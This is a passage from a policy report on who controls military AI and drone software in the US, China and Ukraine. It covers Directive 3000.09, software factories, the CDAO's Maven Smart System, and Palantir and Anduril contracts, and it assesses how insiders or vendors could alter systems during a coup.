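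So far, these steps have centralized acquisition more clearly than operational command. The portfolio manager buys equipment, and West's background is in acquisition. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents the command as an answer to a procurement system that can't keep up with technology. The mission statement in the November memo is mostly about building and sustaining unmanned systems with industry, although it also mentions delivering "persistent combat power". The announcements don't specify which drone units, if any, the new commander would send into battle. The command might prepare drones and crews and then lend them to regional commanders, much as Special Operations Command usually does. In that case, a general at Central Command would still order the strikes.

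A combatant command nevertheless has operational authority over any forces the secretary assigns to it. If Congress or the secretary adds authorities like those of a military service, one commander would hold both. This would affect the reviews under Directive 3000.09, which gives one set of duties to the organizations that develop and test weapons and another to the combatant commanders who use them. Special Operations Command already has both sets of duties. An Autonomous Warfare Command with similar powers could develop a weapon, make the first judgment about whether an update needs a new senior review, and then use the weapon in combat. The under secretaries and the vice chairman could still refuse to approve a new weapon, but they might not hear about an update that the command considered minor.

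The component commands are a partial check on the new headquarters. Officers whose careers depend on the Army or Navy have a reason to object if the headquarters misuses their units, so a faction would have to win them over or hide its plans from them. Hegseth's promise to move decisions closer to the front would spread control further, but it would not spread control over the software if every unit's drones run the same centrally purchased code.

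### China's commissars and Ukraine's drone branch

China's rules address the danger that the army might turn against the country's rulers, which American law mostly leaves implicit. Under China's constitution, the Central Military Commission leads the armed forces and its chairman has overall responsibility for its work. The Communist Party has a commission of the same name with, in practice, the same members. Xi Jinping chairs both, so the People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's leader without going through a civilian defense ministry. China's defense minister doesn't command troops.

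Inside the army, a commander shares authority with a political commissar, who is responsible for loyalty, discipline and personnel. Both belong to the unit's Party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. In an emergency, the leading officers may act first and report to the committee afterward. A colonel who wanted to join a coup would therefore have to persuade or bypass the commissar.

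This arrangement adds a second person who can see and obstruct an order. Commissars, whose specialty is people, can notice that an officer has been meeting a disgraced general, but their formal role doesn't guarantee the technical skills to notice that someone has retrained a vision model. In 2024 China also created the Information Support Force, which runs military information networks and reports directly to the Central Military Commission. That makes it harder for a regional commander to take over the networks and easier for the commission to use them.

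The commissar system also can't guarantee the loyalty of the people who run it. In October 2025 the Party expelled Miao Hua, who had overseen the commissars as head of the commission's department for political work. The official accusations concerned serious breaches of discipline and crimes involving very large sums of money, not a coup. Still, the case suggests that a second chain of supervisors protects the leadership only to the extent that someone supervises the supervisors. And no commissar can check the chairman, because the whole system works for him.

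In February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree ordering the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's armed forces for drones. The branch has a commander and units, some with long combat records. It answers to the commander-in-chief of the armed forces, who answers to the president. Legally, it is closer to a small service than to an American combatant command, which gets its forces from the services.

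Ukrainian infantry and assault brigades keep drone units under their own commanders, so someone who took over the headquarters of the Unmanned Systems Forces would control only part of the country's drones. Delta, the system in which Ukrainian units share maps, video and targets, belongs to the defense ministry. A command chart of the branch would leave out both the brigades' drones and the people who administer Delta. Ukraine designed this arrangement to win a war rather than to prevent a coup, but it probably makes the whole drone force harder to seize.

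### Thresholds, updates and passwords

In all three countries, the public rules are clearest about who may give orders. The table compares how specifically the American rules cover different actions.

| Action | Who the US rules name |
|---|---|
| Order a military operation | The president, the secretary and the combatant commander, who can delegate authority to subordinates |
| Approve a new autonomous weapon | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman at each stage |
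| Waive that approval | The deputy secretary |
| Decide that an update needs a new senior review | Nobody explicitly; the owning service submits the weapon |
| Set the threshold for a particular operation | Nobody explicitly |
| Send an update to weapons in the field | The owning service must test changes, but Directive 3000.09 names no office to release them |
| Hold administrator access | Nobody explicitly; Directive 3000.09 requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering |

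Suppose an approved autonomous weapon attacks any vehicle that scores at least 0.80 for its resemblance to a missile launcher, and a program office lowers the threshold to 0.70. If the scores are accurate, the change reduces the weight given to the harm of a mistaken strike from four times the value of a correct one to about 2.3 times. The algorithm, target type and area stay the same, so an official could reasonably conclude that the weapon doesn't "substantially differ" from the approved version and that no under secretary needs to review it. The change might still go through testing, but testing whether safety features work doesn't determine how many mistaken strikes are acceptable.

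The directive gives the under secretary for research and engineering oversight of priorities for establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Such a minimum rules out the least reliable weapons but permits any setting above it. Commanders can also impose stricter limits through rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops may use force. Those limits reach the software only if someone enters them correctly.

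Updates are a harder case because the directive requires the senior officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. This is a sensible safety measure, but it also means that every approved weapon comes with a fast way to change its behavior, and the officials don't have to list who may use it.

Other Pentagon offices write some of the missing rules. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on September 8. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed adding an under secretary for cyber, information and networks. Neither official is in the chain of command from the president to the combatant commanders, but their decisions about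 who may change software and who may use a network could determine whether a commander's order has any effect.

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to protect weapons from "unauthorized parties", but an administrator with a valid account is technically authorized, even when carrying out an order that is part of a coup. NSPM-11's ban on interference by companies and adversaries has the same gap. To stop such an administrator, the rules would have to require a second person in a different chain of command to approve updates and any changes to thresholds or administrator accounts. The public versions of these documents contain no such general requirement.

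## Military software factories and the Chief Digital and AI Office

The public rules don't specify who releases an update or holds the administrator's password. In the US military, many of the people with these responsibilities work in the services' software factories or in the CDAO. Memos, budgets, audits and staffing records give some idea of how much control these offices have and how much of it depends on contractors or on the officials above them.

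### From code to release

The Pentagon traditionally bought software much as it bought ships, by listing requirements, hiring a contractor and waiting for delivery. A software factory releases small changes often and asks users about each one. It uses two methods, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future'*. "DevSecOps" puts the people who write, secure and run the software in one team, and "agile" development divides the work into "sprints", typically of one to four weeks. Ken Kato, one of the first people hired at Kessel Run, the Air Force's original factory, says defense organizations typically took as long as three years to buy and deploy software, while Kessel Run could do it in three months.

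Suppose an engineer wants to change how a planning tool ranks targets. The details vary between factories, but the change would typically go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Who could stop the change | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A product manager decides what users need | The product manager; whoever controls the budget | The product manager |
| Code | An engineer writes the change and a colleague reviews it | The colleague | The engineer |
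| Test | Automated checks run, and users may try the new version | Testers and users | Whoever writes the tests, by loosening them |
| Security approval | An official accepts the risk of running the software | The official | Nobody directly, but the official can demand fixes |
| Release | An administrator installs the new version | Administrators; a unit that refuses the update | Anyone with release credentials |
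| Use | Administrators manage accounts and watch the logs | Administrators; the official, by withdrawing approval | Administrators, by changing settings |

These checks work best when different people carry them out. A factory can set its pipeline, the software that tests and installs each change, to reject code that a second engineer hasn't reviewed. But whoever administers the pipeline can usually switch that requirement off. Other engineers might notice within a few days, but the change could already be running by then.

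### The authorizing official and the administrator

An authorizing official, a senior person who accepts a system's security risks on the organization's behalf, grants an authority to operate. The official can approve the system, attach conditions, refuse, or withdraw approval later. This power to block is fairly narrow because the official reviews the risk of intrusions and data leaks, not whether the software identifies the right targets. A targeting model with a recklessly low confidence threshold could therefore pass the review.

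A factory that releases software every two weeks can't easily wait for a full review each time. Kessel Run pioneered continuous authorization, in which the official instead approves the factory's people, tools and procedures, then monitors security data from the running system. At that pace, 78 versions could go out under one approval over three years. The official could still shut the system down, but the people who run the pipeline would decide what goes into each version.

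Administrators create accounts, decide which data each user can open, install software and read logs of user activity. They can also lock people out by suspending their accounts. Some can delete logs, unless the system sends copies to another office.

A faction that wanted to paralyze loyal forces could use an authorizing official, although everyone would notice when the screens went blank, and a superior could overrule the official within hours. A faction that wanted to steer a force quietly would need an administrator.

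### Kessel Run, Platform One and the Army Software Factory

Kessel Run's founders wanted the Air Force to have its own "squadron of coders". Starting in 2017, they paired airmen with experienced contractors in a Boston office where nobody wore a uniform, partly so that rank wouldn't settle arguments. According to Bryon Kroger, one of the founders, some senior officers saw this as a license for insubordination. In 2021 Kessel Run rapidly expanded a planning app called Slapshot to help evacuate more than 123,000 people from Afghanistan. Five years after Kessel Run opened, the department had 17 software factories, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

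Kessel Run struggled to keep its coders. According to Kroger, most airmen came for six months, so half the staff changed every six months. Those with three-year postings then moved to jobs unrelated to software, and the top leaders changed every two years. Kroger thinks the factory was "failing" by 2022. Kroger now runs a company that builds military software, and so has an interest in outsourcing. But Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run from 2020 to 2022, also recalls the factory drifting from its methods, mainly because of cuts to the training budget.

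In 2025 Kessel Run's leader, Colonel Richard Lopez, was handing the coding to vendors managed by government engineers. Lopez stressed that "we own the code". Ownership should let the Air Force hire someone else to change the software, but with fewer coders of its own, it will find it harder to change the software itself or spot a bad change. An engineer at Kessel Run told the magazine that very few people knew how to write a contract for this kind of work.

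Kessel Run still builds important software. Its main product, KRADOS, shows refueling plans, aircraft movements and targeting options together. The Air Force has begun installing it in its 21 air operations centers, which direct aircraft around the world. Kessel Run planned to award a contract for the next generation of these centers in June 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center*. Blumenstein reported in *Delivering combat advantage* that Colonel Brian Viola succeeded Lopez in June 2026.

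Platform One gives other software units a shared place to build and host software, along with components that the Air Force has already checked for security. This saves each unit a lot of work, but if someone tampered with a component, the damage could reach every program that used it. Platform One doesn't host everything. The U.S. Air Force lists it as the unclassified environment for a unit that writes electronic-warfare software, but that unit has a different environment, Cloudworks, on the secret network. Platform One lost an important champion in 2021, when Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned. He complained that the Pentagon was putting officers without relevant experience in charge of systems for millions of users.

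The Army Software Factory in Austin, Texas, relies more on soldiers. It began with 25 soldiers in January 2021 and planned to grow to about 180 people, according to Community Impact's *From a rifle to a keyboard* (2021). Companies supplied mentors instead of developers, according to Nextgov's *How the Army Software Factory Preps Soldiers for Future Battlefields* (2021). In January 2026 the Army signed a ten-year agreement with the local community college to support the factory. One of the factory's engineers, a sergeant who used to operate artillery radar, has worked on applications for fires and targeting, according to Fath in *Army & ACC* (2026). The Army has also created a specialty in software applications, which could give soldiers the career path that Kessel Run lacked.

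The Army factory also has a turnover problem. In March 2026, an infantry officer with no software background led six of its teams and was due to leave that summer to command a cavalry battalion (Fath, *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory*, 2026). Several divisions use one of those teams' tools, which shows commanders how much ammunition, water and equipment their units have. Someone who could alter that tool might convince a general that a battalion was out of ammunition.

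### The CDAO's rise and demotion

The CDAO succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 under its chief information officer. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a more senior office that would report directly to the deputy secretary. Memos issued in February 2022 put it in charge of data and AI strategy and of building shared digital infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The office also absorbed the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists, as Defense Daily reported in *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*.

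In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the military would conclude that AI wasn't a priority. A defense official told MeriTalk that the move wouldn't add layers of review. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the move had helped the office work faster.

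Even if Mapes is right, the CDAO now has less independence. The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress responded by having the unit's director report directly to the secretary. The CDAO has no such protection, and in January 2026 Hegseth made Michael the department's sole chief technology officer and kept the CDAO under him. Hegseth's memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), also orders annual reviews to ensure that each such organization "earns its place".

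The CDAO has lost staff as well as rank. Nearly all of the Defense Digital Service's staff resigned in the spring of 2025. The CDAO's current chief, Cameron Stanley, is its fourth permanent one since 2022. The chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, oversees the daily work on AI projects with the leading AI companies, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push*. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump directed that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced. Existing programs were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

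The office still runs some of the military's most widely used software. In May 2026, Stanley told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the office's general AI service, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users and that MSS had more than 50,000. CSIS put the MSS figure at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The CDAO also runs the War Data Platform, which it wants to make the "single source of truth" for military and intelligence data.

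Stanley's testimony also shows how quickly the office can change what commanders see. During the war with Iran, its teams connected new sources of intercepted signals to MSS and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Central Command asked for that data, so this isn't evidence that engineers were overriding commanders. But a team that can add a data source in a day can probably remove one as quickly.

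### The Maven memo of March 2026

The CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and other imagery, had shared responsibility for Maven since 2022. The CDAO paid for MSS licenses and managed the text-processing functions, while the NGA handled the imagery work and produced the computer-vision models. Dividing the program took time, and one official blamed Congress for the delay, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022).

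On March 9, 2026, Feinberg signed a four-page memo ordering the department to make MSS a *program of record* by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg wanted stable funding for MSS because it had become central to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* describes the main transfers:

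| Responsibility | Before the memo | Under the memo |
|---|---|---|
| System administration, oversight and support | NGA | The CDAO's MSS program office |
| Authorizing official for MSS and its commercial cloud | NGA | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Contracts | Several, including one that the CDAO awarded in 2024 | The Army's existing enterprise agreement |
| Computer-vision models | NGA | Apparently still NGA |
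| Permanent home | Unsettled | Possibly a new CJADC2 program office |

According to CSIS, Feinberg wanted the CDAO to take over oversight within 30 days. DefenseScoop reported in *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* that the memo contained almost two dozen instructions and allowed Michael's office to change the deadlines if a step would disrupt service to troops. Most combatant commands referred questions about the transfer to the Pentagon or declined to discuss it, but Northern Command and Transportation Command said they had no concerns. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

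The contracts probably went to the Army because it was convenient. The Army already had a broad agreement with Palantir, so the Pentagon could buy through that instead of negotiating another. Separate deals had also been becoming more common. The Marine Corps had signed for its own MSS license only six months earlier, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). Army contracting officials may now be able to delay an order for licenses, but this doesn't give them access to the software.

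Before the memo, NGA both administered MSS and approved its security, two powers that might be safer apart. The memo moved both under Michael, who also oversees the CDAO's MSS program office. If an administrator misused MSS, the authorizing official would be well placed to object, but both would answer to Michael. Under Directive 3000.09, Michael's office also helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. NGA's model builders, the Army's contracting officials and Palantir's engineers are outside Michael's chain of command, so they provide some separation.

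It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the program. A Pentagon official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests it hadn't settled the arrangement less than two months before the deadline. In November, the announcement of the CDAO's new name listed MSS among the programs the office supports but didn't call it a program of record.

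### How much the technical offices control

Money is one reason to see these offices as centers of power. The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop. Three years earlier, the CDAO's first order under its MSS production contract was worth $153 million, Defense Daily reported in *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A bigger budget lets the office decide which features and connections to build first. But Congress still has to provide the money, and most of it will presumably go to Palantir.

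Everyone else's dependence on MSS is a better reason. The department's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Losing one of eight systems was a nuisance for a headquarters. If it now has only MSS, whoever can suspend its accounts or withdraw the system's authority to operate can leave its staff working from telephones and paper maps.

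The main evidence that the offices are weak comes from their dealings with the services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and wasn't tracking progress toward specific goals. It also found that the military departments were duplicating one another's work, restrictive rules limited data sharing, and few people knew what others had learned from experiments. The CDAO has a major role in CJADC2, so these findings suggest that it couldn't make the services cooperate. Feinberg's memo came almost a year later, but it may not have changed much. In August 2026, DefenseScoop's sources cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little progress in moving MSS beyond fragmented deployments.

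Hegseth doesn't seem to want a central office that commands the services' engineers. Under the January memo, "program offices own the last mile", meaning the services' programs deliver the technology to troops. The memo also requires the services to explain how they will reduce overlap among their software factories, which could leave fewer factories but wouldn't put them under the CDAO.

The technical offices have considerable effective control over the systems they host and much less over the military services. The CDAO can stop MSS, see much of what happens on it and change some of what it shows. It cannot order a strike, and the vision models that mark targets apparently still come from another agency. Even its control of MSS depends on superiors who have moved the office once and the program several times.

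These weaknesses don't make a coup less likely. An office with few engineers has trouble standing up to the Army or Navy, but a faction would also need to recruit fewer people there, and fewer colleagues might notice. Frequent reorganizations add to the danger because new staff don't yet know what normal activity looks like and old accounts may stay open during a handover.

A faction that included the deputy secretary might not need to recruit the existing administrators, because the deputy secretary could presumably reassign the administration of MSS to another office with only a memo, as Feinberg did. The new administrators might still need Palantir's engineers to make the changes the faction wanted. In DefenseScoop's account of a demonstration, Stanley described MSS as Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". The supplier usually does much of the work of running and updating software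 of that kind, and this may be true of MSS.

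## What contracts and security reviews show about Palantir and Anduril

Palantir supplies MSS, and Anduril makes drones and Lattice, software that connects sensors, applications and weapons. Critics make three claims about the power of such companies: that they could stop a system US forces depend on, that they could secretly change it, and that they shape what commanders can do with it. The evidence for the third claim is strong. The companies probably could stop some systems, though doing so would badly hurt their own interests. Nobody has shown that either company secretly changed a military system, although one security review described conditions in which the Army might not have noticed such a change.

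### Who owns what in MSS

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says that Palantir owns the MSS platform and licenses it to the military. But Palantir described the data environment as "government owned, Palantir-operated" in Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI's users 'from hundreds to thousands' worldwide* (2024). Much of the company's military contracting is reportedly classified, so the best public guide to the details is Palantir's standard license for federal customers. The Maven contract may differ, because the terms of a particular order override the standard ones.

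| Part of the system | Owner under the standard license | What the customer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Data the customer loads, and the analysis that comes out | The customer | Anything, though Palantir may process it to run the product |
| The platform's code | Palantir | Run it, but not see the source code that engineers read and edit |
| Models and algorithms that Palantir supplies | Palantir | Use them, but not copy them or build on them |
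| Configuration files, templates and data-integration code that Palantir supplies | Palantir | Modify them as far as using the software requires |
| Settings and tools that the customer's staff create | Probably the customer | Keep and change them, but they may not work without the platform |

The computer-vision models that NGA produces and the language models that other companies supply, such as Anthropic's Claude, presumably come under separate terms.

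A party can own a setting without being able to change it. If an officer enters a threshold of 0.80 in a template that Palantir supplied, the government probably owns the number and Palantir owns the template. Anyone whose account has the right permissions can change the number, and under the standard license the customer is solely responsible for administering accounts.

### Data rights and vendor lock-in

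*Data rights* are the government's legal permissions to use, copy, modify and share a supplier's software and technical information. When a company develops software specially for the military, these rights depend mostly on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it can normally give the code to a competitor, but if the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights. For commercial software, the government generally accepts the same license as other customers.

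Palantir's standard license classifies its products as commercial software developed "exclusively at private expense", but Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers paid for the development of MSS. Both could be right if Palantir built its general platform itself and the Pentagon paid to turn it into MSS. In that case, even generous rights to the military additions would be of little use without the platform they run on.

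The Pentagon has already had this problem with aircraft. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that auditors found in 2006 that the Army and Air Force couldn't maintain some equipment as they wanted, including the C-17 and F-22, because they lacked rights to technical data. The rights the Pentagon usually seeks cover operating, maintaining and installing a system and training people to use it, but not upgrading it. The lack of upgrade rights matters more with AI, because a model that recognizes last year's missile launchers may need retraining to recognize this year's. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued a guide to help its contracting officers negotiate for the rights they need in AI systems.

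Vendor lock-in would remain even if the Pentagon owned all the code. To connect a radar or a database to MSS, engineers have to get permission to use the data, remove errors, convert the format and build a pipeline. In 2023 the Defense Department justified buying MSS without competition partly on the ground that rival systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations" (Poulson 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. If one team needed three weeks to connect each source to a replacement, ten teams would need about a year to connect them all.

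Each contract makes the next one easier to justify, because Palantir connects more sources while its rivals don't. The CDAO's 2024 contract for MSS also went to Palantir without competition. A Palantir executive told reporters that the military would benefit from integrations the company had been doing "for a decade now".

Palantir's standard license makes it even harder for customers to leave. They may not run benchmark tests on the software or study it to build something similar. When a license ends, the customer immediately loses the right to use the software but can ask for 30 days' access to its data. A headquarters that waited until then to look for a replacement could save its data but might go a year without a comparable system.

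### The enterprise agreements and the "Funding Palantir" memo

The Army has made it much easier to buy from both companies. In July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) merged 75 Palantir contracts into one enterprise agreement, which the whole Defense Department can use for up to ten years. In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) did the same with more than 120 purchases from Anduril. The Palantir agreement has a ceiling of $10 billion and the Anduril contract $20 billion, but the Army hasn't committed to spending either sum.

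The agreements may even strengthen the government's legal position. Before the Palantir deal, the Army listed consistent data rights among its aims, according to a notice on Sweetspot, a contracting website. One set of terms is easier to enforce than 75 sets. But the Army awarded Palantir the agreement without competition because it believed no other company could supply what it wanted, according to the contract record on HigherGov. The Army promised that the Anduril contract wouldn't replace competition on future programs.

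Actual orders are smaller but growing. In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its main MSS contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025). In September 2026, the Army ordered eight more TITAN vehicles, mobile ground stations that process sensor data for targeting. The orders were worth a combined $192 million to Palantir and Anduril, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*.

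In a one-page memo signed on August 4, 2026, "Funding Palantir", Deputy Secretary Feinberg told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for more money through the end of 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*, noted that Feinberg didn't specify the products or the source of the money. The memo mentions Palantir's help in understanding delays in producing and maintaining munitions, so the money may have little to do with targeting.

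Agencies can skip competition on a few grounds, such as urgency or the lack of any other capable supplier. Feinberg cited none of them, according to *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Pentagon official told Vincent that the memo was "standard practice" and that other companies get similar ones, but declined to name any. Officials may still have to document a legal ground before signing a contract. The memo is better evidence of Palantir's access to the deputy secretary than of any technical control over the forces.

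The Defense Intelligence Agency refused to consider a commercial product for its new data-analysis system, and Palantir filed a protest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Palantir won a similar lawsuit against the Army in 2016, so an agency that wants to build its own software may have to defend that choice legally.

### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The "black box" that alarmed the Army in 2025 was an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Army wants NGC2 to connect drones, guns, radios and vehicles that often can't exchange data. Its four layers are transport (the radio and satellite links), infrastructure, data and applications. On July 18, 2025, the Army gave a team led by Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)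 prototype award* (2025). Palantir and Microsoft were on the team. Lockheed Martin later won a competing award to build a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division.

On September 5, seven weeks after the Anduril award, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for the prototype's security approval, called it "very high risk" in a memo. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army couldn't see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report, any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and no log recorded what they did. The system also ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that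 needed checking.

Chiulli blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system", Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Chiulli warned of both insiders and outside attackers but didn't accuse Anduril or Palantir of misusing the system. Without logs, the Army would have struggled to tell whether a soldier, a contractor or a spy had opened a file.

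Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That could be true, since the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, but the statement doesn't address the complaint about access and logs. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the process of finding and fixing weaknesses. He said developers had fixed most of them within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*.

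All three had a stake in the program, so their assurances are not strong evidence. The Army's later practice is better evidence. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Army was scanning every application's code and assessing its risks before letting it into the system. Army Cyber Command had spent a year assessing the system's defenses. During one test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. This defense is useful, but whoever writes the monitoring rules can also cut off an application that soldiers need.

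### Lattice becomes the common data layer

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer for both divisions. The baseline combines Anduril's Lattice with Palantir's Foundry, another data platform, and "associated software deployment tools", according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). A third company, Raft, provides tools for converting data and the registries that list available data and services.

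Lockheed remains in charge of adapting NGC2 for the 25th Infantry Division, but must now do so on top of Anduril's baseline. Anduril expected to finish installing the baseline by the end of the year, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. The system Axios saw that summer included more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, all built around Lattice. The Army could easily replace one of those applications, but to replace Lattice it would have to reconnect all of them.

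The whole Army doesn't yet depend on the system. Soldiers at the July exercise lost access to parts of it when connections failed, and some kept maps on whiteboards as a backup. Lawrence (2026) reported that the Army has requested $4 billion for fiscal 2027 and was still working out how to scale the system after the exercise. The whiteboards are a modest safeguard, since a unit that can fight without its tablets is harder to paralyze by interfering with them.

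### Engineers with the units and executives in uniform

At both divisions, the lead company works directly with commanders. Its staff write new applications, adjust algorithms and connect equipment such as jammers and small battlefield computers. An Anduril manager said this includes working with a unit on how soldiers "update their fight", which goes well beyond repairing software. Commanders also give the vendors instructions, and had them redesign the login after soldiers complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles.

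Public descriptions of NGC2 don't specify which accounts these engineers hold. Palantir's standard license requires customers to give its support staff the accounts and on-site or remote access they need, including access to the customer's network. An engineer with that access might be able to read logs, repair data pipelines and install new software versions. On a classified network, the engineer would also need a clearance, and military administrators could limit or suspend the account.

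In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. One was Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and the others came from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. They are part-time advisers, and the commission does not put Sankar in command of troops who use MSS.

The more realistic concern is a conflict of interest. Business Operators for National Defense, a Pentagon program launched in February 2026, brings selected executives into military procurement, and Vincent's sources said it had influenced the "Funding Palantir" memo. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are helping make policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. An executive who helped weaken the testing rules could make later abuses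 harder to detect without altering the software. Sankar's authority over Palantir's engineers, though, would be far more useful to a faction than a reserve commission.

### Shaping what commanders can do

Palantir says its customers make the decisions. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, the company says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This correctly describes formal authority, but Palantir representatives also told Janes that the platform can automate much of the rest of the process. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, understood them to mean that a person could approve a target and the system would then connect the sensor to the weapon. The approving officer would depend on the software for nearly everything before and after that decision.

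Palantir has also made choices that a military lawyer might expect to make. In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that it had begun building principles from the laws of war into its defense platform several years earlier, though no customer or law required it to. This may well have protected civilians, but it also means that Palantir's engineers had to decide what some of those principles require in practice, perhaps by choosing which warnings an officer sees.

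Licenses impose cruder limits. Under Palantir's standard terms, customers may use the software only for the purposes, configurations and modules specified in their order. A commander with a module for tracking supplies couldn't simply use it to track targets. In 2024, the CDAO paid Palantir $33 million to bring other companies' tools into the data environment, so a rival might need Palantir's help to reach commanders through MSS.

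The customer can still overrule the supplier on much of this. It can order different features, write its own tools or pay another company to connect a tool. But a commander during an operation has to use whatever the software already offers.

### Changing a system in secret

Palantir's standard license lets the company decide what goes into its updates and bars customers from decompiling the software, scanning it or trying to discover its source code. In NGC2, Anduril and Palantir also supply the tools that install new versions. An engineer at either company could therefore plausibly hide a change in an update. Colleagues who review code could catch the change before release, and military administrators might refuse or delay the update.

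Since the Army scans every NGC2 application, it must have obtained broader permission than Palantir's standard license gives, at least for that program. But code scans mainly look for security flaws. If an engineer added a rule that dropped one type of truck from the map after NGA's model had correctly identified it, a scan could easily miss the rule because it contains no virus and leaks no password. Testers would have a better chance of catching it if they reran 1,000 recorded scenes with known answers after each update, provided that some of the scenes included that truck.

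In the letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which was mainly about immigration enforcement, Palantir also described an "indelible audit log" that covers all interactions with its platforms. Such a log should help investigators catch an officer who misuses data. It offers less protection against the company that wrote the logging software, unless the military keeps its own copy of the log and has engineers who can work out what each software update did.

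Whether Palantir could see customers' data without permission is also disputed. A Swiss army report raised the possibility of access to sensitive data, and a spokesperson replied that there was "no truth to it whatsoever", according to TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*. Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that each customer's copy of its software is legally, technically and operationally separate. If so, someone who took over one agency's copy wouldn't automatically get the others, but Palantir could still send a bad update to several copies.

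### Stopping a system

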